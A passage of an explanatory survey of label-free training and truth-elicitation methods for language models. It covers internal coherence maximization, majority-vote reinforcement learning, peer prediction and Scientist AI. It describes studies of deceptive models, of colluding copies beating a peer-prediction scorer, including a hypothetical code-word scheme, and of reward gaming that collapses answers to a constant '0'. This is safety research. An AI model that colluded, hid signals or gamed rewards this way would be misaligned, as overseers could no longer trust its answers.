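The researchers designed one task that they expected ICM to fail. They generated pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the sun, and always counted that one as "better". They told the model only to pick the better poem. ICM did no better than chance, because nothing in a pretrained model connects a poem's quality with the sun. The method can find only concepts that are already salient to the model and that the model connects with the task.

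### An assistant trained without human labels

Wen and colleagues also applied ICM to Claude 4 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. The pretrained version labelled 5,000 pairs of replies according to which was "more helpful, harmless, and honest". Because the texts were long, the team replaced the prompts full of examples with a faster procedure. They split the data into parts, trained a model on all but one, and used that model to relabel the remaining part.

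The researchers trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train an assistant over 250,000 rounds of reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant with a reward model based on human labels. The two did about equally well on average, but the one trained without human labels was better at chat and safety and worse at mathematics and programming.

Another reward model, built on Claude 4 Opus, scored this comparison. The result therefore shows that an assistant trained to score well on one reward model also scored well on another. If both models gave higher scores to a confident tone or a pleasant falsehood, the assistant would have been rewarded for it in training and again in the evaluation. An earlier experiment, which Anthropic announced in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, had the same limitation. In that experiment, the preference model of Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured an assistant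 trained without human labels over one trained with them.

Testing the reward models themselves gives more direct evidence, because the benchmark specifies in advance which reply in each pair is better. Claude 4 Sonnet's reward model, trained on 5,000 pairs with ICM labels, was right 79% of the time on average. That was about 6% better than a reward model trained on 512 human labels, but worse than one trained on 5,000 human labels. On two difficult parts of the test, chat and mathematics, most of the reward models were close to chance, while the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%, so the model could still learn something from human labels that it did not learn from its own.

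### Where the supervision comes from

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, argue that a model can improve by studying its own guesses because the supervision is already in the pretrained model, which has learned from vast amounts of text which statements tend to go together. They define the *coherence* of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability. The joint probability is the probability of the first answer, times that of the second given the first, and so on. They prove that favouring coherent answers favours simple patterns over complicated ones, with simplicity measured by the model's own probabilities. The method's accuracy guarantee is stronger the more closely those probabilities match the process that generates the right answers.

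That condition is also the weak point. If a misconception is common in the training text, labels that follow it will be coherent too.

ICM's score differs slightly from this definition because it predicts each label from all the others instead of in sequence. To see why this matters, suppose, as an idealised case, that a model considers two rules possible for 100 claims. With probability 0.9 the labels mark what is true, and with probability 0.1 they mark what most people believe. The rules disagree on 20 of the claims. If all the labels follow popular belief, then for any one claim, the other 99 labels include at least 19 that reveal which rule is in use, so the model predicts the remaining label with certainty. P is therefore zero, as it would be for the true labels. The log of the joint probability is still higher for the true labels, by ln 0.9 − ln 0.1, or about 2.2, but this advantage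 stays the same however many claims there are. In real models, small differences in how well each rule fits the data could easily outweigh it.

Even the preference for a labelling over the same labelling with every label flipped may weaken in more capable models. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models examples of film reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative" swapped. Small models mostly labelled new reviews in the usual way, but larger ones often adopted the swapped labels. The models also switched back and forth between the two behaviours during pretraining, so the same method might work differently on versions of one model saved a short time apart.

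### Simpler methods do almost as well

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which components of the method matter. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* reports results as the share a method recovers of the gap between an untrained model and the same model with golden labels. For example, if the untrained model scores 60%, the model with golden labels scores 92% and another method scores 84%, that method has recovered 24 of 32 points, or 75%.

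| Source of the labels | Gap recovered with prompts | Gap recovered with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels, or predictions made with their help | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Repeated prediction with contradictions removed | 83–100% | 91–99% |

The first row is more surprising. A few examples with random labels show the model the kind of task and the form of the answer, and for some tasks that is nearly enough to match golden labels. On the Alpaca task, one example with a random label came within one percentage point of golden labels. On the mathematics task, random labels reached only about 61% accuracy, compared with about 68% for golden labels.

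The method in the second row adds two steps. The model's predictions become the examples in its next prompt, which is called *bootstrapping*. Between rounds, software removes contradictions by keeping the answer the model is most confident of and rejecting those that conflict with it. The procedure doesn't explicitly maximise P, although bootstrapping may raise it as a side effect. It is also much faster than ICM. It labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes, whereas ICM needed hours for 256 because it has to recompute its predictions for every existing label each time it considers a new one.

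These results held for training sets of about 2,000 examples. With about 30,000 examples, golden labels raised accuracy by roughly ten more points. The simple methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to between 50 and 55%. Shrivastava and colleagues think that a large set of correct labels teaches the model something new, which no method of drawing out existing knowledge can do. They did not test ICM at this size.

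They also found reasons to discount some of the original results. On TruthfulQA, the rule for spotting contradictions relied on the true labels, so the near-perfect result on misconceptions was not fully label-free. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that does not host a national government, and the proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The dataset marks all four as wrong, so the rule required them to share one label. A model that is sure Rome is wrong then labels the other three correctly too.

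On the gender task, the untrained model scored about 75% in their tests, compared with about 65% in the original study. Golden labels reached about 78%, leaving only three points to recover. A better prompt drew out most of the ability that ICM had seemed to draw out.

### Stress tests: what if truth is not the most salient feature?

The tasks above are convenient because they have about as many true claims as false ones, every claim has a definite answer, and no other feature competes strongly with truth. In the online discussion of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a researcher who mentored follow-up work on ICM wrote that his excitement would depend on a harder case, in which an AI knows very well what people want to hear but believes something else.

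Canavan and colleagues published tests of this kind in February 2026. They removed each of the three convenient properties in turn and compared several prompting and probing methods for getting answers from Llama 3.1 models. The prompting methods included bootstrapping, and the probes included contrast-consistent search and a simpler probe that follows the direction in which the differences between "yes" and "no" vary most. The researchers left out ICM because it takes a lot of compute, and used bootstrapping as the nearest substitute because its labels are about as accurate. The results are therefore strong evidence about this family of methods but only indirect evidence about ICM.

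In the first test, the model saw a right and a wrong solution to a mathematics problem. The prompt also attributed one of the two answers, chosen at random, to a professor. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra exclamation and question marks in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of grammatical tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the loss depends on how salient the distraction is, and that an authority's opinion is far more salient to a language model than punctuation.

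They then used data in which the competing feature occurs naturally. One dataset contains statements by politicians that the website PolitiFact has checked, and a statement's political leaning is unrelated to whether it is correct. With a prompt about whether a statement was left-wing, every method sorted the statements by political leaning, as it should. With a prompt about whether the statement was factually correct, almost every method still sorted the statements more by politics than by accuracy. The same thing happened with comments from news sites. With a prompt about whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapping tracked toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness.

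In the poem experiment, the model's representation of the task did not include the desired concept, and the method did no better than chance. Here the method finds a coherent concept other than the one people asked for. This failure is more dangerous because the labels look orderly and the model assigns them high confidence.

### One-sided data and questions without answers

Developers who want a model to detect rare misconduct will have many harmless examples and few harmful ones, or none. Canavan and colleagues tested this situation with sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a harmful program. They measured the chance that a method ranks a safe sequence above a malicious one, where guessing scores 0.5. When 99 or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them exceeded 0.75. Results were already weak with balanced data, apparently because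 the methods responded to irrelevant features such as answer length.

The results on one-sided mathematics data were more confusing. The two probing methods did much worse when every training solution was correct, as expected, since they subtract the average "yes" and "no" activations. For the same reason, they should have failed when every solution was wrong, but they did as well as with balanced data, or better. The researchers call this surprising and do not explain it. This unexplained result is a reason to be careful with simple predictions about when these methods will fail.

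The third test mixed mathematics problems with political value judgements, such as whether the right to bear arms should count as a fundamental liberty. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and give the value judgements a score in the middle. Write V_M and V_P for the variance of the scores on mathematics and politics, and d for the difference between their averages. The measure of relative confidence was

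½V_M / (½V_M + ½V_P + ¼d²)

If the scores for politics and mathematics have the same average, this gives 50% when their variances are also equal and 94% when the variance for politics is a sixteenth as large. Every method without access to the right labels stayed below 60%, including some that ranked the mathematics solutions well. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), bootstrapping marked all the politically liberal answers as correct, whereas a method that had identified truth would have given the political claims similar scores. Some of the other methods had only learned to distinguish mathematics from politics.

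### Help from several probes and from easy cases

Truth may be among the hundred or so most salient features in a dataset even if it is not the most salient one. Canavan and colleagues therefore combined 128 or 256 probes into an *ensemble*. In one version, each new probe joins with its sign reversed if it disagrees with the existing group on most examples. In another, probes get more weight if they do well on a simple task with known labels, such as deciding which of two numbers is larger.

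This helped in some cases. Ensembles made from the directions of greatest variation were the only method that followed factual correctness instead of politics on the PolitiFact data, but they did not solve the problem with the news comments. The clustering method that had removed planted words in earlier experiments made no appreciable difference when the distraction was a professor's opinion.

The simple labelled task belongs to a second approach, *easy-to-hard generalization*, in which a model or probe learns only from cases that people can judge reliably, like the reporter in the vault example. Its great advantage is that the labels show which concept people want. It also never uses the hard examples for training, so it does not matter if they are one-sided. In the test with computer commands, a probe trained only on number comparisons scored 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model, better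 than any other method with one-sided data, but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter model.

Other studies also find that such transfer is unreliable. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used the answers of thousands of language models to rank the questions in six datasets by difficulty. Training on only easy or only hard questions did not consistently improve performance across the whole range. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports a more extreme failure. Probes trained on simple factual statements were almost perfect on statements of the same kind, but those that used activations from certain early layers misclassified nearly every statement containing "not". Probes on the middle layers did not have this problem.

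Easy examples also leave open which concept a model should learn. Wen, Wu and co-authors gave models claims that were obviously true or obviously false, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan. They then tested the models on surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there, and on popular misconceptions. A model that has learned "what is true" and one that has learned "what sounds true" agree on all the easy examples but disagree on the test. The models switched repeatedly between the two concepts during pretraining, even while their results on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable.

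Canavan and colleagues trained probes on correct labels for easy examples and on the contrast-consistent loss, which needs no labels, for hard ones. This combination seems sensible because each part could make up for what the other lacks. Like the ensembles, these probes sometimes beat the other methods, but no method was reliable on all three challenges.

### Failures that nobody sees

The researchers could detect each of these failures because they had the right answers. The methods are meant for situations in which nobody has them, where the usual warning signs are missing. ICM can score a labelling highly even if it follows a professor's opinions, because such a labelling can be highly predictable and free of contradictions. Testing the model on held-out labels that it produced itself does not help either, since they follow the same wrong rule.

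Testing on questions that people can answer may even favor a less truthful model. Suppose a model has learned to report what experts believe, and experts are right about 97% of the questions they can judge and half of those they can't. If the test uses questions the experts can judge and takes its labels from them, this model scores 100% and a perfectly truthful one scores 97%. Developers would choose the first model and then use it on the questions experts can't judge, where it is wrong half the time.

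Even knowing when to stop the search can require correct labels. Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published ICM code on the Alpaca data, using settings that Wen's team had confirmed. Label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search over 256 examples finished. They could see the peak because they had the correct answers, but someone using the method without those answers, as intended, would have trained a model on labels less accurate than coin tosses. The method can work, since one member of Wen's team had earlier replicated the original findings independently with different code and another model. But other researchers told Shrivastava and colleagues of similar problems.

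Labels can also influence which method researchers choose, even if the method doesn't train on them. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied how to train a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one. Two of them spent a week tuning four earlier methods, including a form of unsupervised elicitation. On a dataset of chat preferences, the best of the four closed 23% of the gap to training with correct labels. A team of AI agents then found methods that closed up to 97% of it. The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see their scores. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on Anthropic's own preference data, it improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise.

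Canavan and colleagues recommend testing new methods on data that have known answers but also contain the distractions expected in real use. A method that follows a professor's opinion in such a test should not be trusted to find hidden lawbreaking by an AI, one of the uses they have in mind. Passing the test shows only that a method can resist the distractions its testers thought of. The real data may contain others that are just as salient to the model but that no person would notice.

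## Rewarding agreement between answers: majority vote and peer prediction

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs an automatic check, such as a stored answer or a software test, for every training question. Majority-vote training instead samples many answers to each question from the model, treats the most common one as correct, and rewards the answers that match it. These labels change as the model learns, because they come from the current model at each step. Internal coherence maximization also takes its labels from the model, but fixes them before the final training starts.

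Like majority voting, peer prediction scores answers against other answers, but it rewards an answer for how much it helps predict someone else's. The two methods differ most when every answer is the same, because majority voting then gives full marks and peer prediction gives none.

### When a vote beats a single answer

If each of N answers is independently right with probability p, the chance that more than half of them are right is

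Σ (N choose k) pᵏ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above N/2

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses a formula of this kind to explain why voting works when p, the chance that a single answer is right, is above one half. With p = 0.6, a vote among 25 answers is right about 85% of the time, and a vote among 101 answers about 98%. With p = 0.4, those figures fall to 15% and 2%, so extra samples make a wrong result more likely.

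The condition on p applies to each question separately. A model that is right 60% of the time overall might be right in every sample on 60% of the questions and wrong in every sample on the rest. Voting would not improve that model's accuracy. The requirement is a little weaker for questions with many possible answers, because the right answer only has to be the most common one.

### One step of training

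In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 answers to each of 16 mathematics problems at every training step. Software extracted the final answers, ignored attempts without a readable one, and gave a reward of 1 to each attempt that matched the most common answer and 0 to the others.

Suppose the model answers each of two problems eight times, and the right answer to both is 12. The table shows each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward for that problem.

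| Problem | Answer | Times given | Advantage from the vote | Advantage from the true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 6 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| A | 15 | 2 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| B | 10 | 5 | +0.375 | −0.25 |
| B | 12 | 2 | −0.625 | +0.75 |
| B | 7 | 1 | −0.625 | −0.25 |

On problem A, the majority vote rewards the same answers as the true label would. On problem B, it reinforces a wrong answer and discourages the right one, though it also discourages the wrong answer 7.

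### Why the favourite answer should win

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that continued training on a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's initial favourite answer to 1, whether or not that answer is true. Let p* be the probability of the favourite, the model's likeliest answer. With enough samples, the vote returns the favourite, so the expected reward is p*. In the simplest model of training, each answer has one adjustable score, and the probabilities depend on these scores. Gradient ascent then raises the favourite's score at the rate p*(1 − p*) and lowers the score of a rival with probability pⱼ at the rate p*pⱼ. The favourite's lead therefore keeps growing, and the scores stop changing only when p* reaches 1.

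If a model answers "10" 40% of the time and "12" 35% of the time, training it on majority votes should eventually make it always answer "10". With few samples, the runner-up sometimes wins a vote, so luck can decide close cases early on. On this account, voting can teach the model to give its most common answer every time, but can't correct that answer if it is wrong.

Experiments have exceeded that limit. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites a method called TTRL, which applies majority-vote training to the test questions themselves, without their answers. TTRL raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote by Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 66.4% to 85.2% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. On some questions, the most common answer must have changed from wrong to right. The simple model cannot produce this change because it treats each question separately,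 whereas a real language model uses the same parameters for all of them.

### Early gains, then one answer for everything

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections of problems and tested it on other competition problems. Its peak accuracy was about double its accuracy before training. With training on two of the collections, it matched a model trained with true labels. On the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, it reached about 75% of the final performance of a model trained with true labels.

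On DAPO, the accuracy of the model trained on majority votes peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell steeply, while the model trained on true labels kept improving slowly. The vote reward jumped just as accuracy fell. Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs and found nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. Accuracy collapsed similarly on the easier MATH collection after more than two passes through the data.

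This goes further than the argument about favourites, which predicts one fixed answer per question. A single answer to all questions earns the same perfect reward and may be much easier to learn. The size of the training set seems to matter. When the researchers trained on only 30 competition problems, the samples converged on one answer for nearly every problem, but accuracy stayed high. They suspect the model settles on an answer to each of the 30 problems and then stops learning, since every advantage is zero once all the samples agree. A large training set keeps supplying problems on which the samples still disagree.

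In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) give easier-to-read examples of the same behaviour. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 1,024 science questions, with 16 votes per question. The model improved for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846, it correctly calculated that a sucrose solution of a given concentration needed 68.4 grams of sucrose. It also correctly derived τ₀/k as the maximum speed of a wheel driven by a torque τ₀ against friction proportional to its speed. It then gave 0 as its final answer to both questions. All the samples agreed on 0, so the reward was 1.0.

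The model could still solve these two problems. The reward depended only on the final answer, and training had led the model to give final answers that no longer followed from the reasoning above them.

Of the models Rahman and colleagues report on, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra training on mathematical text, kept improving under majority voting. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics while its training reward rose. They also tried *self-certainty*, which rewards a model for concentrating its probability on a few possible next words, but training collapsed in every setting.

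Wilson and colleagues cite earlier research that found that Qwen models improve at mathematics under rewards unrelated to correctness. Even an early gain in a Qwen model is therefore weak evidence that the model learned from the votes which answers were right.

### Why many wrong votes do little harm

Wilson and colleagues explain the early success by looking at whole batches of questions. For each sampled answer, they recorded the gradient, the direction in which reinforcing that answer would move the model's parameters. They could then compute the updates that votes and true labels would each produce for the same answers.

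For Qwen3-4B-Base, the most common answer was right on only about 34% of the training questions at the start. The researchers compared the two updates on questions where the samples included both right and wrong answers, because true labels give no signal on other questions. After they corrected for sampling noise, the updates pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error, in all five models they examined.

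Their explanation is that a wrong label hardly affects the model's answer to its own question. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. The rest came from the other questions in the batch. Wrong labels therefore do harm only if they push the parameters in a common direction.

Let B be the number of questions in a batch and ε the share with a wrong vote. Let ρₑ be the average alignment between the errors on different questions, and ρ_g the alignment between the true-label gradients, where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 the same direction. If errors and true gradients are of similar size, the sideways error R, as a fraction of the true-label update, satisfies

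R² = ε × [1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

For ε = 0.3 and ρ_g = 0.02, which is close to one of the measured values, a batch of 256 questions gives an R of 0.22 if the errors are unrelated and 0.35 if they are as well aligned as the true gradients. With 10,000 questions, R falls to 0.04 if the errors are unrelated but only to 0.30 if they are aligned, because no batch is large enough to remove a shared error.

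In the measurements on Qwen3-4B-Base, ρₑ was below 0.001, about the same as for a random reward. Wilson and colleagues then deliberately corrupted true labels in a smaller model. They either flipped rewards at random or flipped them by length, marking the longest right answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers right. In the last column of the table, 1 means an update has the same direction as the true-label update. The figures are estimates, so they can slightly exceed 1.

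| Source of the reward | Answers with the wrong reward | Agreement in direction |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Flips by length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Flips by length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |

One fifth of the rewards were wrong in both of the first two rows, but only the errors that followed a rule misled the model. The same distinction applied to a forecast resolver's errors.

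Majority votes can therefore replace true labels when mistakes are specific to individual questions. Mathematics fits this condition because a calculation can go wrong in many unrelated ways. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail when a misconception affects many questions, or when training repeats the same questions until their errors accumulate.

Even in their own runs, training with true labels worked better in the end. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a 64-sample vote on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with vote training and to 84.5% with true labels. Vote training improved single answers more, raising their accuracy on the 134 hardest problems from 18.5% to 37.4%. Of 66 hard problems whose majority answer was wrong at the start, 13 had a correct one after vote training, nearly three times the rate that resampling alone would produce.

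These findings are consistent with the collapses. The runs lasted only 26 steps, with two parameter updates per step, whereas the collapse on DAPO took at least 400 steps. The errors from successive steps were slightly aligned, so they accumulated a little faster than they would by chance. The collapsed state also breaks the condition, because once "0" starts to win votes on many unrelated questions, the errors are no longer specific to any one question and a larger batch cannot cancel them.

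### Variants that delay the collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so true labels for 1% of the DAPO problems were enough to find a good stopping point. Training is then no longer entirely label-free, but it needs few labels.

They also trained a model on only the easiest third of DAPO. These problems can be chosen without labels, by how often the most common answer occurs. The model then completed three training passes without collapsing and did about as well as one trained with true labels on all of DAPO.

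Another option is to take the votes once, from the original model, and keep those labels fixed. A constant answer then loses its advantage, because the labels differ from problem to problem. Shafayat and colleagues found this much more stable and about equally accurate. But it may slow learning. Wilson and colleagues compared the original model's votes with current votes late in a run. The original votes were right on 33% of questions and the current ones on 35%, but the original votes produced only 63% of the true-label update, compared with 98% for the current ones.

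*Co-rewarding* (2025) has the model answer both the original and a rephrased version of each question, and uses the votes on one version to label the other. This should discourage answers that depend on accidents of wording. On three Qwen models, the accuracy of the votes stayed stable, whereas it fell sharply with ordinary voting. A model that always answered "0" would still give matching answers to both versions, so the stability probably comes from making that outcome harder to reach.

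Measured gains from such changes are mostly modest. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, weight votes by the model's confidence and make smaller updates on questions where the samples contain very few distinct answers. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 33.2% before training, 51.6% after training with ordinary voting, and about two percentage points higher with their method. Training with true labels raised accuracy to 78.7%, but every training run used the test questions, so that figure partly reflects memorised answers.

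According to figures Wilson and colleagues collected, RESTRAIN, a method that adds penalties based on the model's own votes, recovered 97% of the gain from true labels on one model and 81% on another. They estimate that the plain method of Shafayat and colleagues recovered between 55% and 100%. The models and tests differ, so comparing these figures cannot show how much of the difference is due to the penalties.

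A model's earlier training may matter as much as the choice of variant. Rahman and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on examples of worked reasoning. Majority voting then improved the model, although it had made models from the same family worse before. It did not improve the model when the examples contained only final solutions.

All these methods still base the reward on the model's own answers. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as it relies less on independent evidence.

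### Peer prediction pays for information

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction in 2005 as a way to get honest feedback from people when nobody can check it. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. Several models answer the same question, and each answer gets its score as follows:

1. One model's answer, the *source*, is up for scoring. Another model's answer is the *target*.
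2. A separate model, the *expert*, states how probable the target is before it sees the source.
3. The expert reads the source and states the probability again.
4. The source earns ln(probability after) − ln(probability before).
5. The procedure repeats for every pair of answers.

Suppose the expert estimates a 0.5 probability that a peer will answer "yes", and raises this to 0.8 after reading the source. If the peer answers "yes", the source's score is ln(0.8/0.5) = ln 1.6, or about 0.47. If the peer answers "no", the score is ln(0.2/0.5), or about −0.92. If the expert's 0.8 estimate is accurate, the source's average score is 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92, or about 0.19.

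If everyone always answers "yes", the expert already expects that answer. Its probability is 1 before and after, so every source earns ln 1 = 0. The model that answered 0 to all its science questions would have earned nothing under this scheme.

The next table assumes that each respondent privately believes the answer is "yes" for half of the questions and that any two respondents agree 80% of the time.

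| What the respondents do | Average score of the source |
|---|---|
| Everyone reports honestly | 0.19 |
| The source alone reverses its answers | −0.64 |
| The source alone answers at random | −0.22 |
| Everyone always says "yes" | 0 |
| Everyone reverses their answers, and the expert expects it | 0.19 |

### The equilibrium result

Honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no respondent can expect to gain by reporting otherwise if all the others are honest. Qiu and colleagues prove this for any number of respondents, extending an earlier theorem for three. They also prove that no other equilibrium gives any respondent a higher expected score. The expert has a reason to be honest too, because it can earn the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule, for its predictions.

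With an honest expert, the average score equals the *mutual information* between two answers, which measures how much knowing one helps predict the other. The proof relies on the fact that changing an answer by some rule, or leaving part of it out, cannot make it more informative about what others believe.

The theorem assumes that all respondents and experts start with the same probabilities for everyone's answers. Models with different training will not. A second theorem allows such differences if there are enough respondents and experts, drawn at random from the same population. Let I₀ limit how strongly one answer can change the probability of another, and L₀ how far two participants' starting probabilities can differ, both on a logarithmic scale. If there are A possible answers, then with probability 1 − δ nobody can gain more than ε by being dishonest, provided that the numbers of respondents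 and of experts are each at least

[16(I₀ + L₀)/ε] × ln[(I₀ + L₀)/ε + A/δ]

For a question with four options, I₀ = L₀ = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 1,470 respondents and as many experts. The main experiments used four respondents and, in most cases, one expert, so the theorem guarantees nothing about groups that small. It does give a reason to expect larger groups to work better, which they did.

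### Weak experts and strong respondents

For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 subjects and withheld the correct answers. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. Four copies of Llama then answered the questions, one of them instructed to deceive. An expert model with only 135 million parameters scored the answers, and the researchers used 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers to train the model that had learned from deceptive answers to prefer the higher-scoring ones.

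This restored most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than having a model grade the answers directly, even when that model had 7 billion parameters. However, most of the copies were not deceptive, so the model that had learned to deceive could recover by learning to answer as they did. The same training changed ordinary models little, so the experiment gives no evidence that peer prediction can make an honest model know more.

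The comparison with judges used honest and deceptive versions of the same model. Judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still distinguished the two versions when the respondents were more than 100 times larger than the expert, and it generally did better as the size gap widened. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. A juror who can work out the answer alone has little use for a witness, so honest and lying witnesses earn similar scores. A weaker juror depends on the witness, so a lie harms the prediction more.

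The trend is uneven in the detailed results. This table shows how often the honest version of Qwen2.5-7B scored higher than its deceptive version. Chance would give 50%.

| Expert | Honest version scored higher |
|---|---|
| SmolLM-360M | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 80.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 67.3% |

The 3-billion-parameter expert did worse than chance, although smaller and larger models did well. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several experts on questions with known answers and keeping the best, which again requires a small amount of labelled data.

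Detecting deception is also easier than detecting error. Across a mix of models, the correlation between an answer's peer-prediction score and its correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one (a negative correlation means that higher scores went with lower accuracy). For a 7-billion-parameter judge it was 0.24. Correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low, as Qiu and colleagues point out, and averages by subject give a better picture. With these averages, the correlation reached 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

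### Shared errors

The equilibrium result is about honesty rather than truth. If respondents share a false belief, their honest reports are false, and the score cannot reflect that.

Peer prediction can even reward a model for knowingly repeating a falsehood. Suppose a popular website labels claims true or false by tossing a coin. Most models have learned its verdicts and repeat them 90% of the time. One model has learned both the verdicts and the truth. If it reports the website's verdict, the expert's probability for a peer's actual answer rises from 0.5 to 0.9 nine times out of ten and falls to 0.1 otherwise, for an average score of 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37. If it reports the truth, the expert's probability stays at 0.5 because the truth doesn't help predict the other models' answers, and the model scores 0.

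The theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes each respondent has a single private answer to report or distort. A language model has learned many things about a question, including what other models tend to say. When these point to different answers, the one most informative about its peers' answers may not be its best estimate of the truth. Majority voting fails on the same example, since the website's verdict would also win the vote.

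### Coordinated answers

An equilibrium protects against one respondent changing its behaviour while the others keep theirs, but not against a group changing together, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. In one test, four copies of Llama answered and Mistral-7B was the expert. A single deceiver scored worse than the honest copies, but two or three deceivers scored better. A much smaller expert, SmolLM-360M, resisted deception better and gave mixed results only when three of the four copies were deceptive.

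In another test, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models from three different families, small experts still favoured honesty. So the method does more than identify the majority, at least with a suitable expert.

Training makes coordination more likely than this one-at-a-time reasoning suggests. If the respondents are copies of one model, every update changes all of them, so they shift together without planning to. They might also learn to agree on something other than the answer. Suppose each copy adds a code word, one of 1,000 equally likely words, which it derives from the question by a rule too complicated for the expert to work out. The word has a probability of 0.001 before the expert reads the source and nearly 1 afterwards, so it adds about ln 1,000, or 6.9, to the score, compared with 0.47 for an honest "yes" in the example above.

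The risk grows with the length of the answers. In these experiments, answers were typically 300 to 1,000 words long, and the reasoning, which makes up most of the text, dominated the score. Shared habits of phrasing can make a peer's text more predictable whether or not the conclusion is true. The collusion tests used models instructed to deceive, so they do not show what models would learn if training rewarded coordination for thousands of steps.

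### More than one equilibrium

Always answering "yes" is an equilibrium too. If everyone else does it, no answer can improve the expert's prediction, so nobody gains by being informative. Honest reporting by the whole group earns a higher reward, but once the group has settled on a constant answer, the first member to go back to honest reporting gains nothing.

Reversed answers are harder to exclude. If everyone says "yes" for "no" and the expert has learned the convention, the score is 0.19, the same as for honest answers, because a one-to-one change of labels preserves all the information. This is consistent with the theorem, which proves only that no equilibrium scores higher than the honest one. Contrast-consistent search had the same problem with its two mirror-image probes.

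In practice the starting point probably favours honesty. The models have learned ordinary language, in which "yes" means yes, and a model that reverses its answers while the others don't gets a lower score. A few questions with known answers would also expose a group that reversed everything, but not models that answer honestly wherever people can check and repeat the website's verdict everywhere else.

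## Scientist AI: training text marked by who said it and what was observed

Scientist AI is a proposed system that would learn from human writing without assuming that what people write is true. Its training data would record that a website made a claim and leave the model to infer whether the claim is correct. Majority voting and peer prediction don't record who said what, so both can reward a model for repeating a popular website's false claims.

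Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in 2025 to build Scientist AI. The system's central part, the *Predictor*, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the formal case for the Predictor. It traces unwanted goals in today's models to imitating people, who have goals of their own, and to being rewarded for answers that people like. The Predictor's training is meant to avoid both.

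### From text to probabilities

Before training, software would rewrite every source as one of two kinds of record, a step Bengio and colleagues call *contextualization*. A *factual observation* is a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone actually ran, or a proven statement. A *communication act* records that a named source said something, with the date and place. For example, "the Earth orbits the Sun" would be a factual observation, while "the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward" would be a communication act. Anything doubtful would become a communication act. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) put even the claims in scientific papers in that category.

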